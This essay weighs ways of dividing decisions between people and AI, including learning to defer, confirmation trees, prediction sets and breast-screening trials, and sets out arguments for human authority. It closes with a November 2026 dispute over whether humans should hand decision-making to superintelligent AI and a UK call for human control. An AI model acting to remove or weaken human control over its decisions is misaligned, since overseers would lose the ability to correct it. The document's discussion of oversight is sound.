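Suppose the hospital also lets her override the software on the scans it is confident about. She does this 40 times, 10 times rightly and 30 times wrongly:

- Deferral with overrides = 768 + 10 − 30 + 160 = 908 correct, or 90.8%

The overrides lose 20 of the 28 correct diagnoses that deferral gained. They would help only if more than half were right, which is hard to achieve on scans where the software is right 96% of the time. But if the hospital forbids overrides, 32 patients get a wrong diagnosis that no doctor reviews.

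The software's uncertainty isn't always a good guide to what the doctor should see, because a scan that is hard for the software may be even harder for her. Suppose the 200 unsure scans are of two kinds:

| | Scans | Software right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred image | 100 | 72 | 65 |
| Unusual anatomy | 100 | 60 | 95 |

If the software keeps the blurred images and passes only the images with unusual anatomy to the doctor, the total rises to 768 + 72 + 95 = 935, and the doctor has half as many images to read.

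A system can learn such differences from records of the doctor's past decisions. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed this method, learning to defer, in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). In the version that Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, describe, a classifier makes predictions and a "rejector" decides whether the classifier or the human handles each case. Training works roughly as follows:

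1. For each past case, the developers collect the data the software would see, the human's answer and the right answer.
2. The rejector assigns the case. If it keeps the case, an error by the classifier counts. If it passes the case on, an error by the human counts.
3. The training procedure adjusts the classifier and the rejector together to reduce the total number of errors.

Training doesn't penalise the classifier for mistakes on cases it doesn't decide, so it can specialise in the others. In *Predict Responsibly*, systems trained this way were more accurate at every rate of deferral than systems that deferred without considering the decision-maker's strengths. The best of them beat both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier.

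Step 3 is hard because standard training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and a count of errors changes in jumps. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag proposed a smooth substitute that leads to the fewest possible errors, given enough data and a flexible enough model. But Mozannar and colleagues later found that this and other existing methods failed on a simple artificial problem that had a perfect solution. They also proved that when the classifier and the rejector are each limited to a straight boundary through the data, no efficient method can guarantee results noticeably better than tossing a coin, even if a perfect pair exists. The proof assumes a widely believed conjecture about which problems computers can solve quickly.

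This is a worst-case result, and the researchers offer a slow exact method for moderately sized problems and a better smooth substitute for larger ones. For a hospital, data may be the greater obstacle. The method needs many scans with both a confirmed diagnosis and the doctor's own answer, and few hospitals record her answer separately once she has seen the software's. The method also treats her accuracy as fixed, although it might fall or rise if she receives only difficult scans.

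The doctor has no authority over the scans the software handles itself, but her department gains some authority over the software's rules. It can set requirements that a doctor deciding one scan at a time can't impose. Mozannar and colleagues show how to cap the share of cases the system passes on, so that people have time for them, and how to require equal error rates across demographic groups.

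### Letting the person choose what to hand over

A hospital could keep the doctor in charge by letting her delegate. She would look through the scans, keep the ones she wanted and give the software the rest. Suppose she is right on 80% of all scans and again keeps 200. If she can't tell where she is better than the software, her 200 are no different from the others:

- Delegation by the doctor = 160 + 720 = 880 correct, or 88%

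This is 20 fewer than the software gets right alone and 48 fewer than when the software chose the 200. The doctor and the software are as good as before, and each handles the same number of scans, so the difference of 48 comes entirely from who chooses the 200.

In experiments published in 2022, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found that people and an AI together beat the AI alone when the AI delegated tasks to people, but not when people delegated tasks to the AI. People were willing to use the AI, but they misjudged which tasks they were good at and so kept the wrong ones.

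This objection is weaker in broken-leg cases. A doctor who knows that the spot on a patient's scan is an old scar has a specific reason to keep that case, and doesn't need an accurate sense of her general ability. Delegation should therefore work better if she keeps a case only when she can name such a reason.

### Combining separate judgements

Aggregation uses a formula to combine separate judgements, so nobody has to know their own strengths. In 2022, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues developed a method for combining a person's confidence with an AI's. Byun and Wilder note that the method identifies conditions under which a mixed team beats one made up only of people or only of AI models.

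The basic calculation multiplies odds. Suppose cancer and no cancer are equally likely at the outset, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the software's. The doctor puts the probability of cancer at 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3, and the software's estimate is 20%, or 1 to 4. The product is 7 to 12, a probability of 37%, so the answer is "no cancer". If she had said 90%, the product would have been 9 to 4, or 69%, and the answer "cancer". Her confidence affects the answer, but she can't override it. The formula also needs estimates, based on past cases, of how reliable each party's probabilities are and how far their errors overlap. Without these, it will repeat the mistakes in Peng and colleagues' theorem.

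Zöller and colleagues applied aggregation to medicine in 2025. Combining physicians' diagnoses of written cases with those of language models gave more accurate results than combining diagnoses from physicians alone or models alone.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a much simpler method that needs no past data. They start from the adviser arrangement's main weakness, which is that it relies on people to tell good advice from bad. Their "hybrid confirmation tree" avoids this:

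1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges without the AI's help, breaks the tie.

The researchers tested the tree on ten existing datasets rather than on new cases. The datasets contained over 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and reoffending. For every possible pair of unaided people, the researchers calculated what the pair and the AI would have decided together using the tree. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

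The gain comes from how each arrangement settles disagreements. In an average 100 cases, the person and the AI disagreed on about 34, and the AI was right on 21 of those. People with advice switched to the AI's right answer only 34% of the time, although they kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. This gives approximately:

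| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right (21 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who received the advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| A second person who hasn't seen it | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| The AI, always | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

On these averages, the tree does no better than the AI alone, but the results differ between tasks. The tree narrowed the gap without closing it on tasks where people with advice did worse than the AI, and increased their lead where they already did better.

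A little algebra shows when to expect each result. On a yes-or-no question, the tree departs from the AI's answer only if both people reject it, so in effect it requires two people for every override. If h is each person's accuracy, a is the AI's, and all errors are unrelated, the tree beats the AI when:

- h² × (1 − a) > (1 − h)² × a

The left side is the chance that two people correctly overrule the AI, and the right side is the chance that they wrongly overrule it. If people are right 80% of the time, the tree helps until the AI reaches about 94% accuracy, and if they are right 70% of the time, it helps until about 84%. Real limits will usually be lower, because people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. In the data, tie-breakers were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong.

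When the AI explained its answers, the tree did clearly better than the adviser arrangement in 11 of 16 comparisons and clearly worse in 3, all on fake hotel reviews. People alone were right on only 51% of those reviews, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance.

Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the tree costs more, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. Some of the tree's advantage may come from that extra person, since the adviser arrangement used only one. A fairer test would let people with AI advice consult a colleague too. A hospital could limit the cost by having junior doctors judge first and senior doctors break ties. People in the weakest third were 17 points more accurate in a tree with a tie-breaker from the strongest third than with AI advice. With a tie-breaker from the weakest third, the tree was slightly worse than advice for everyone.

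The first doctor loses the final say because the software and a colleague can outvote her. But on a yes-or-no question, at least one person must have reached the winning answer independently. That arguably gives people more control than they have when a doctor approves whatever the software suggests.

### Choosing from a shorter list

Another way to avoid relying on people to judge advice is to restrict their choice. The software removes the options it considers unlikely, and the person must pick one of those that remain. The usual technique, conformal prediction, uses past cases to decide how long the list should be:

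1. The hospital decides how often the list should include the right diagnosis, say 95% of the time.
2. The software scores every possible diagnosis for 1,000 past scans whose true diagnosis is known.
3. The hospital sets a cut-off that the true diagnosis passed in about 950 of them.
4. For a new scan, the list contains every diagnosis that scores above the cut-off.

If the new scans resemble the old ones, the list will include the right diagnosis about 95% of the time. A clear scan might produce a list of one diagnosis, and a doubtful scan might produce five. A stricter cut-off shortens the list, which makes the doctor's choice easier, but it leaves out the right diagnosis more often, and then she is certain to be wrong.

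Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested such lists on 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about distorted pictures in 16 categories. People alone were right 76% of the time, and the AI alone 85%. In a strict version, people had to choose from the list, while a lenient version added the option "Other", which let them name any category. People did better with the strict version at every cut-off that produced competitive results. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, explain why. With the lenient version, people gave a right answer that was missing from the list in fewer cases than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on it.

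Restricting choice can also improve a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out one burning square. An AI agent rated the burning squares, and the system let the player choose only among those rated close to the best. The researchers varied how close a rating had to be, from allowing any burning square to allowing only the one rated highest.

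Players' reward falls with every square that catches fire. With the best setting, their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people playing alone and 2.31% higher than the AI agent's. This is synergy, even though the AI was much better at the game than the players were. The method has a built-in advantage because its settings range from the person alone to practically the AI alone, so the best setting, if the researchers can find it, can't be worse on average than either. They tried 45 settings, and the best result among so many is probably partly due to luck, so the small lead over the AI may be an overestimate. The study also tested only one simple game, with players who were not firefighters.

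The most accurate list can be disturbing. We can recast a numerical example from De Toni and colleagues as a diagnosis. A spot has a 40% chance of being a scar, 35% of being an infection and 25% of being cancer. When the spot is a scar, the doctor guesses at random. She never confuses infection with cancer, but she mistakes each of them for a scar 40% of the time.

- With all three options: 0.40 × 1/3 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 49% correct
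- With only infection and cancer: 0 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 60% correct

The best list helps the doctor by leaving out the likeliest diagnosis, which confuses her, but it also guarantees that every patient with a scar gets a wrong diagnosis. Conformal prediction can't produce this list because it always includes the likeliest option first.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case as the number of options grows. Even getting close to the best list is hard in the worst case. This hardly matters with 16 categories, because a computer can check all 65,535 possible lists. A faster method, which adds one option at a time, did equally well in their simulations. On pictures as distorted as those in the earlier experiment, simulated people were right 92.5% of the time with its lists, compared with 77% alone and 86% for the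 AI. The simulated people's errors followed the pattern of real people's errors, but the researchers gave the method this exact pattern, which it wouldn't have in practice.

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count a case as harm if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. Suppose a doctor gets 80 of 100 scans right alone and 88 with lists. If the right diagnosis is missing from five lists, and she would have recognised it in three of those cases, the lists have made three patients worse off even though her overall accuracy has risen.

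Their method lets a hospital limit this harm before it uses the system on anyone. The hospital takes scans that doctors have already diagnosed unaided and counts those where the doctor was right but the list would have omitted her answer. This count is accurate if shortening a list never causes a doctor to miss a right answer that is still on it. The assumption is plausible but can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe what the same doctor would have said about the same scan with a different list. The hospital can then rule out any cut-off that would cause harm in more than, say, 1% of cases. A lower limit on harm generally means lower accuracy.

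Advice can also turn right answers into wrong ones, as it did 23 times in the skin disease study, but those physicians could have kept their original answers. A doctor who must choose from a list containing only infection and cancer can't answer that her patient's spot is a scar, even if she knows it is.

### Breast screening

The largest real-world tests of reallocating decisions come from breast screening. Many programmes have two radiologists read every scan independently, but there are too few radiologists for the work, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed two readers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this arrangement or to standard double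 reading between April 2021 and December 2022.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also consult the software's findings. About 90% of scans went to a single reader, so 100 scans required about 110 readings (90 + 2 × 10) instead of the 200 that double reading requires. This is a reduction of about 45%, and the measured reduction was 44.2%.

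The trial's latest results, published in *The Lancet* on 31 January 2026, concern interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, often because the screening missed them. The table combines detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* with interval cancer rates from HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The last row is derived from the other two.

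| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80% | 74% |

The fall in interval cancers could be chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that the rate was not worse by more than a preset margin. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the rise in the share of cancers found was statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis in which 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

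Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been noticed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The European panel considers the benefit real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would provide better evidence.

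MASAI supports using AI to allocate radiologists' time but is weaker evidence for letting software decide cases. At least one radiologist read every scan, and the software decided only whether a second radiologist would too. The trial also can't separate the effect of this allocation from that of the software's advice, which may account for much of the gain. In a Korean study covered by *Ten Years*, where one radiologist normally reads each scan, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 without anyone reallocating readers.

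ScreenTrustCAD, another study of two radiologists and an AI, came closer to aggregation. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists couldn't see the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a conference of radiologists for a decision, even if neither reader had flagged it. One radiologist and the AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI as the only reader detected 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). By this measure, the AI could replace the second radiologist, and perhaps the first as well, with little or no loss in detection.

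Germany's PRAIM study was much larger, with 463,094 women, but it did not assign them to groups at random. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it. Radiologists called back slightly fewer women with AI (37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3), and a larger share of those women had cancer (17.9% compared with 14.9%). The results are in the same direction as MASAI's, but differences between the women or the radiologists in the two groups could explain part of the gap.

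### Which powers people keep

Under deferral, aggregation by formula and restricted choice, people give up some or all of their authority over individual cases but remain in charge of the rules. When a doctor delegates, she keeps her authority over each case, as radiologists do under MASAI's arrangement.

| Arrangement | What a doctor with a decisive fact can do | Rules that people can still set |
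|---|---|---|
| Deferral | Nothing, unless the scan reaches her | Which scans the software keeps, and how many it passes on |
| Delegation by the doctor | Keep the scan and decide it | Which scans she may hand over |
| Aggregation by formula | State high confidence, and perhaps still lose | How much weight each opinion gets |
| Confirmation tree | Vote, and lose if her colleague sides with the software | Who breaks ties |
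| Restricted choice | Use it only if her diagnosis is on the list | How long the lists are, and how much harm is acceptable |
| MASAI's allocation of readers | Act on it | Which scores require a second reader |

A hospital could add an exception for decisive facts to any of these arrangements. This would be risky, because people used their freedom badly when lenient lists let them leave the list for any reason. Requiring the doctor to name the fact, as with any other override, might preserve most of the gain, but nobody has tested this combination.

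People also have to check the cases they no longer decide. In the example of 1,000 scans, the software is wrong on 4% of those it keeps, so doctors who re-read 50 of these a week would find about two errors if they recognised every one. As with counts of disagreements, they would need many weeks of results to tell a real change in the error rate from chance.

A software update can also change a rule's effect without anyone changing the rule. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of the software used in MASAI. The older one gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, installing the update would change which women get a second reader, so whoever has authority over the rule would need to decide again where to set the cut-off.

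## Which arguments for human authority do not rest on average accuracy?

People with the final say often make more errors than the AI would alone. In its 2022 report on human-AI teams for the US military, a National Academies committee still held that humans should generally have authority over the AI, "for both ethical and practical reasons". The committee stated those reasons briefly, so readers have to partly reconstruct the arguments behind them.

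The ethical argument for human authority starts from the fact that people are legally and morally responsible for what they do. It also assumes, though the committee doesn't say so, that it is wrong to hold people responsible for what they can't control. So if a commander must answer for a missile strike, the commander must be able to stop it.

The committee also gives practical reasons:

- AI is brittle, has hidden biases and lacks a model of cause and effect, so for the foreseeable future it can't operate alone in many complex and novel situations.
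- Even future generations of AI are very unlikely to resolve the uncertainties of a military operation in the time available.
- People work more effectively when they are highly engaged.

The claims about what AI can't do have weakened most. Since 2022, AI agents have done nearly all the work of a large meta-analysis, and GPT-5 has diagnosed difficult kidney cases more accurately than specialists. But neither task involves an enemy trying to deceive the system, as a battle does, so the committee may still be right about war. The worry about hidden biases has held up better. Nesta found that its AI analyst's choice of method depended on the programming language.

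Progress in AI hasn't weakened the point about engagement, but that point is a poor argument for the adviser arrangement. A doctor who signs a hundred AI-drafted reports in a morning has formal authority but very little engagement. The National Academies themselves warn that people monitor automation poorly and don't judge an AI's recommendations independently. This supports giving people a substantial part of the work, which is different from giving them the final say.

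The ethical reason for human authority and the arguments about who hears the people affected, who chooses the system's aims and who can prevent a disaster would apply even to a very accurate AI.

### Someone must answer for the decision

Suppose the software misses a cancer and the patient dies. The family can't demand an explanation from the software, sue it or ask a regulator to suspend it. If a doctor had made the decision, they could hold the doctor to account in all these ways.

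But the person held accountable may have had little control over the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room didn't show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident, but newspapers mostly blamed the operators.

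Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the nose rose far enough, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so each attempt to lower the nose set the warning off again. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

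US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and "the final authority" over its operation. Elish observes that this rule has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over most of the flying.

She doesn't claim that operators are blameless or that automation is bad. The Air France pilots had enough information to recover, and automation has made flying much safer. Her evidence is a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. She also describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error, while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer rightly took the blame, perhaps partly because investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public.

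Elish therefore challenges where we place accountability but not the need for it. A hospital could give the doctor enough time and information to control the outcome, or accept responsibility itself for the software it chose and configured. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some legal liability requires only a causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the opportunity to act otherwise. A hospital could thus owe compensation for every missed cancer even if no doctor had decided any of the cases.

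Accountability requires that some person or organisation answer for the system, but not necessarily that the person at the end of the process decide each case. It is also a reason not to put someone in that position unless they have real control.

### Someone must hear the people affected

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Those clients generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score, so they couldn't have explained it either.

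People who exercise power over someone arguably owe that person reasons, a chance to reply and a real possibility that the reply will change the result. On this view, even a correct decision based on an accurate score can be illegitimate if nobody listened to the person it affects.

One objection is that a human decision-maker often provides none of this. A loan officer may listen to an applicant and still refuse the loan because the score is low. The reasons people give may not be their own, as with the analysts who reused an AI agent's arguments. Most patients would also presumably prefer a correct diagnosis from software to a wrong one from an attentive doctor.

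These points count against requiring a person to approve every decision, but not against a right of appeal. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and has 20 hours of staff time to review them. If an officer must approve every decision, each applicant gets 72 seconds. If software decides and 20 of the people it refuses appeal, each of them gets an hour with someone who can look up the data and reverse the decision. Under the second arrangement, people no longer have the final say in 980 cases, but applicants who want a hearing get a much better one.

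Appeals don't help people who never learn that something went wrong. A patient whom the software wrongly clears of cancer has no reason to complain until she has symptoms, so somebody still has to check a sample of undisputed cases.

An AI might also hear appeals more patiently and accurately than a person. That would be enough if the applicant is owed only a correct and well-explained answer, but not if she is owed an answer from another person, who lives under the same rules and can be moved by her complaint. More data on accuracy won't settle which of these she is owed.

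### Someone must choose the aim

Software can estimate that a spot on a lung has a 3% chance of being cancer. Whether 3% justifies a biopsy depends on how bad it is to miss a cancer compared with performing a needless biopsy. If p is the probability of cancer and a missed cancer is 20 times as bad, a biopsy is worthwhile when:

- p × 20 > (1 − p) × 1, which means p > 1/21, or about 4.8%

If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%. The patient with a 3% chance of cancer should then have the biopsy, but not if a missed cancer is only 20 times as bad. More scans would improve the 3% estimate, but they can't determine whether 20 or 50 is the right ratio.

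The same problem arises when a system optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. Improving a bail algorithm's predictions of missed court dates doesn't make it account for the jobs defendants lose while in jail.

This is a good argument for letting people choose the aim, but not for letting a doctor decide how to apply it on each scan. She might treat a missed cancer as 20 times as bad as a false alarm on Monday and 50 times as bad on Tuesday, whereas software would apply the department's agreed number every time.

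Some values vary from case to case. A patient may want to postpone a biopsy because she is caring for her dying husband. That preference is hers, so it supports giving the final say to her rather than the doctor. The software could prompt her to enter her preferences.

A more capable AI would still lack authorisation from patients and voters, even if it could predict their preferences better than doctors or politicians do. A perfect opinion poll wouldn't make an election unnecessary, because people vote to give someone the right to govern as well as to express what they want.

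### Someone might prevent a disaster

Average accuracy counts every error equally, so a human check can lower it and still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are far worse than the ones it adds. In an invented example, software sets the dose for 100,000 radiation treatments a year. Doctors can override it, and their overrides cause 200 more ordinary errors a year than they fix. A faulty update could give dangerous doses to many patients at once, which the hospitals consider as bad as 100,000 ordinary errors. Measured in ordinary errors avoided, the yearly benefit of letting doctors override is:

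- 100,000 × (chance of a disaster × share that doctors stop − chance that doctors cause one) − 200

| Yearly chance of a disaster without doctors | Share that doctors stop | Yearly chance that doctors cause one | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0 | +300 |
| 1% | 10% | 0 | −100 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0 | −150 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.4% | −100 |

In the first row, the human check is good insurance, even though it lowers average accuracy. The other rows show how easily this can change. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% and doctors never cause one, they must stop at least 20% of disasters to justify the ordinary errors they add.

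The usual experiments are too small to measure these numbers. A 1% yearly chance of disaster, at 100,000 treatments a year, averages one disaster per ten million treatments, so a trial with 1,000 cases would almost certainly not include one. Trials in which the AI beats people on average therefore neither refute nor support the argument.

The evidence on human checks is discouraging. People tend to miss rare errors. At Three Mile Island, the operators overrode an automatic safety system that was working, which is the kind of mistake in the last row. A person who spends years approving sound decisions may also be badly prepared for an unsound one.

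The safeguard could be a second, independent machine instead of a human. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking down. The car was a modified Volvo, and Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in autonomous mode. According to Elish, that system would probably have stopped the car in time.

The argument is much stronger for a narrow power to intervene. If the doctors could override only the 2% of treatments with unusually high doses, and the ordinary loss fell in proportion, it would drop from 200 errors to 4. With a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, they would then need to stop only 0.4% of disasters, instead of 20%, to offset that loss. This assumes that the disaster would show up among those treatments, so the hospitals would also want someone who can shut the whole system down.

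### Rules that require a human

Governments often respond to such arguments by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies of this kind for government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and that the policies therefore make it easier to adopt faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing their flaws.

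A court's purchase of an unreliable risk score shows how this could happen:

1. Critics object that the score is unreliable.
2. The court replies that a judge will always make the final decision, and introduces the score.
3. The judge fails to notice its errors, as people often do.
4. When someone is wrongly jailed, the company says that its product only gave advice, and the court says that the judge was free to disagree.

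The promise of human oversight helped the score overcome criticism and then let both organisations shift the blame. Green calls the result a false sense of security. This goes further than Elish's objection, because the human's presence affects whether anyone adopts the system as well as who takes the blame when it fails.

Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to government agencies. Before using an algorithm to help make a decision, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and, if it relies on human oversight, provide evidence that the oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process. Green calls this institutional oversight, as opposed to oversight by an individual reviewer.

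For the court, this would mean testing whether judges catch the score's errors before relying on judges to catch them. The agency might find it hard to justify using any algorithm for a decision that requires balancing several aims rather than predicting one outcome.

The proposal's main weakness is that it places the burden of proof only on the new system. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied chose worse than the algorithm did. A court that kept those judges because nobody could yet prove the algorithm safe would also be making a choice, and that choice would harm defendants. It would be fairer to hold the existing human process and the proposed one to the same standard of evidence. An agency should still have to show that oversight works, because it makes a factual claim when it cites a reviewer as a safeguard.

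### Meaningful human control

If a human's presence isn't enough, one proposed standard is "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Many governments endorsed the idea without agreeing on its meaning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it by adapting a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is truly the person's own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second.

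For a machine, these tests become two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts about the world. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may justifiably hold them responsible for it.

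A system can give right answers and still fail the tracking condition. A well-known image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow. Lung software that recognised cancer from the type of scanner used for very sick patients would have the same fault, which its accuracy in one hospital would hide.

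The tracing condition requires a single person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the software's programmers know that it mistakes old scars for tumours but assume that doctors will deal with this. The doctors accept responsibility for their diagnoses but think the software is more reliable than it is. Neither group has both kinds of understanding, so nobody has control, even though a doctor signs every report.

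On this account, the person in control doesn't have to be the one who decides the case. The system may follow the reasons of designers, legislators or policymakers, and control may come from decisions they made long beforehand. Engineers can also increase control by changing the surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could be under meaningful human control if it runs only in a lane separate from them.

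A NATO working group set requirements closer to the adviser arrangement. According to the National Academies, the group concluded that a human with meaningful control must have freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, an adequate understanding of the situation and the ability to predict what the system will do. A doctor with eight seconds per scan clearly does not meet these requirements. A hospital committee that set the rules months ago might meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions but have no time to affect a particular diagnosis.

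Their account doesn't settle whose moral reasons are relevant. They also acknowledge that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control over it. The commander is then culpable, but the attack is still unacceptable. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, writes that the idea still doesn't give enough explicit guidance for systems on which people's safety depends.

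### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

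SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and its clients made the decisions. The CJEU rejected this argument in December 2023, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges were also concerned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because applicants couldn't get an explanation from SCHUFA and the bank wouldn't have one to give.

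Under the ruling, a decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person formally makes it. The ruling's reach is less clear. According to a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the result depended on a factual finding about how lenders behave. If a doctor's diagnoses match the software's on 95% of scans, the rate of agreement alone can't show whether she is copying it or both are good at reading scans.

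The European Commission later proposed to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among the member states no longer contained the change.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. For most uses, the article doesn't require a human to approve each decision. However, when a system is used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some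 exemptions for policing and border control.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment effective 27 July postponed them. According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of a product. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices among the products. A lender therefore has another year to prepare, and the requirements for a hospital's scan-reading software probably start later.

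Article 14 is more realistic than simply requiring a human in the loop, because it identifies automation bias as a risk. But an interface that lets a doctor notice errors doesn't guarantee that she will. Green's demand for evidence would address this if regulators asked to see how many errors the overseers catch.

### The dispute of November 2026

The argument among AI companies became public on 25 November 2026, when Axios published *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.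 Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek reported that Amodei, replying to an Axios report, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

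Five days after the Axios story, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The government published his call as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Burnham warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

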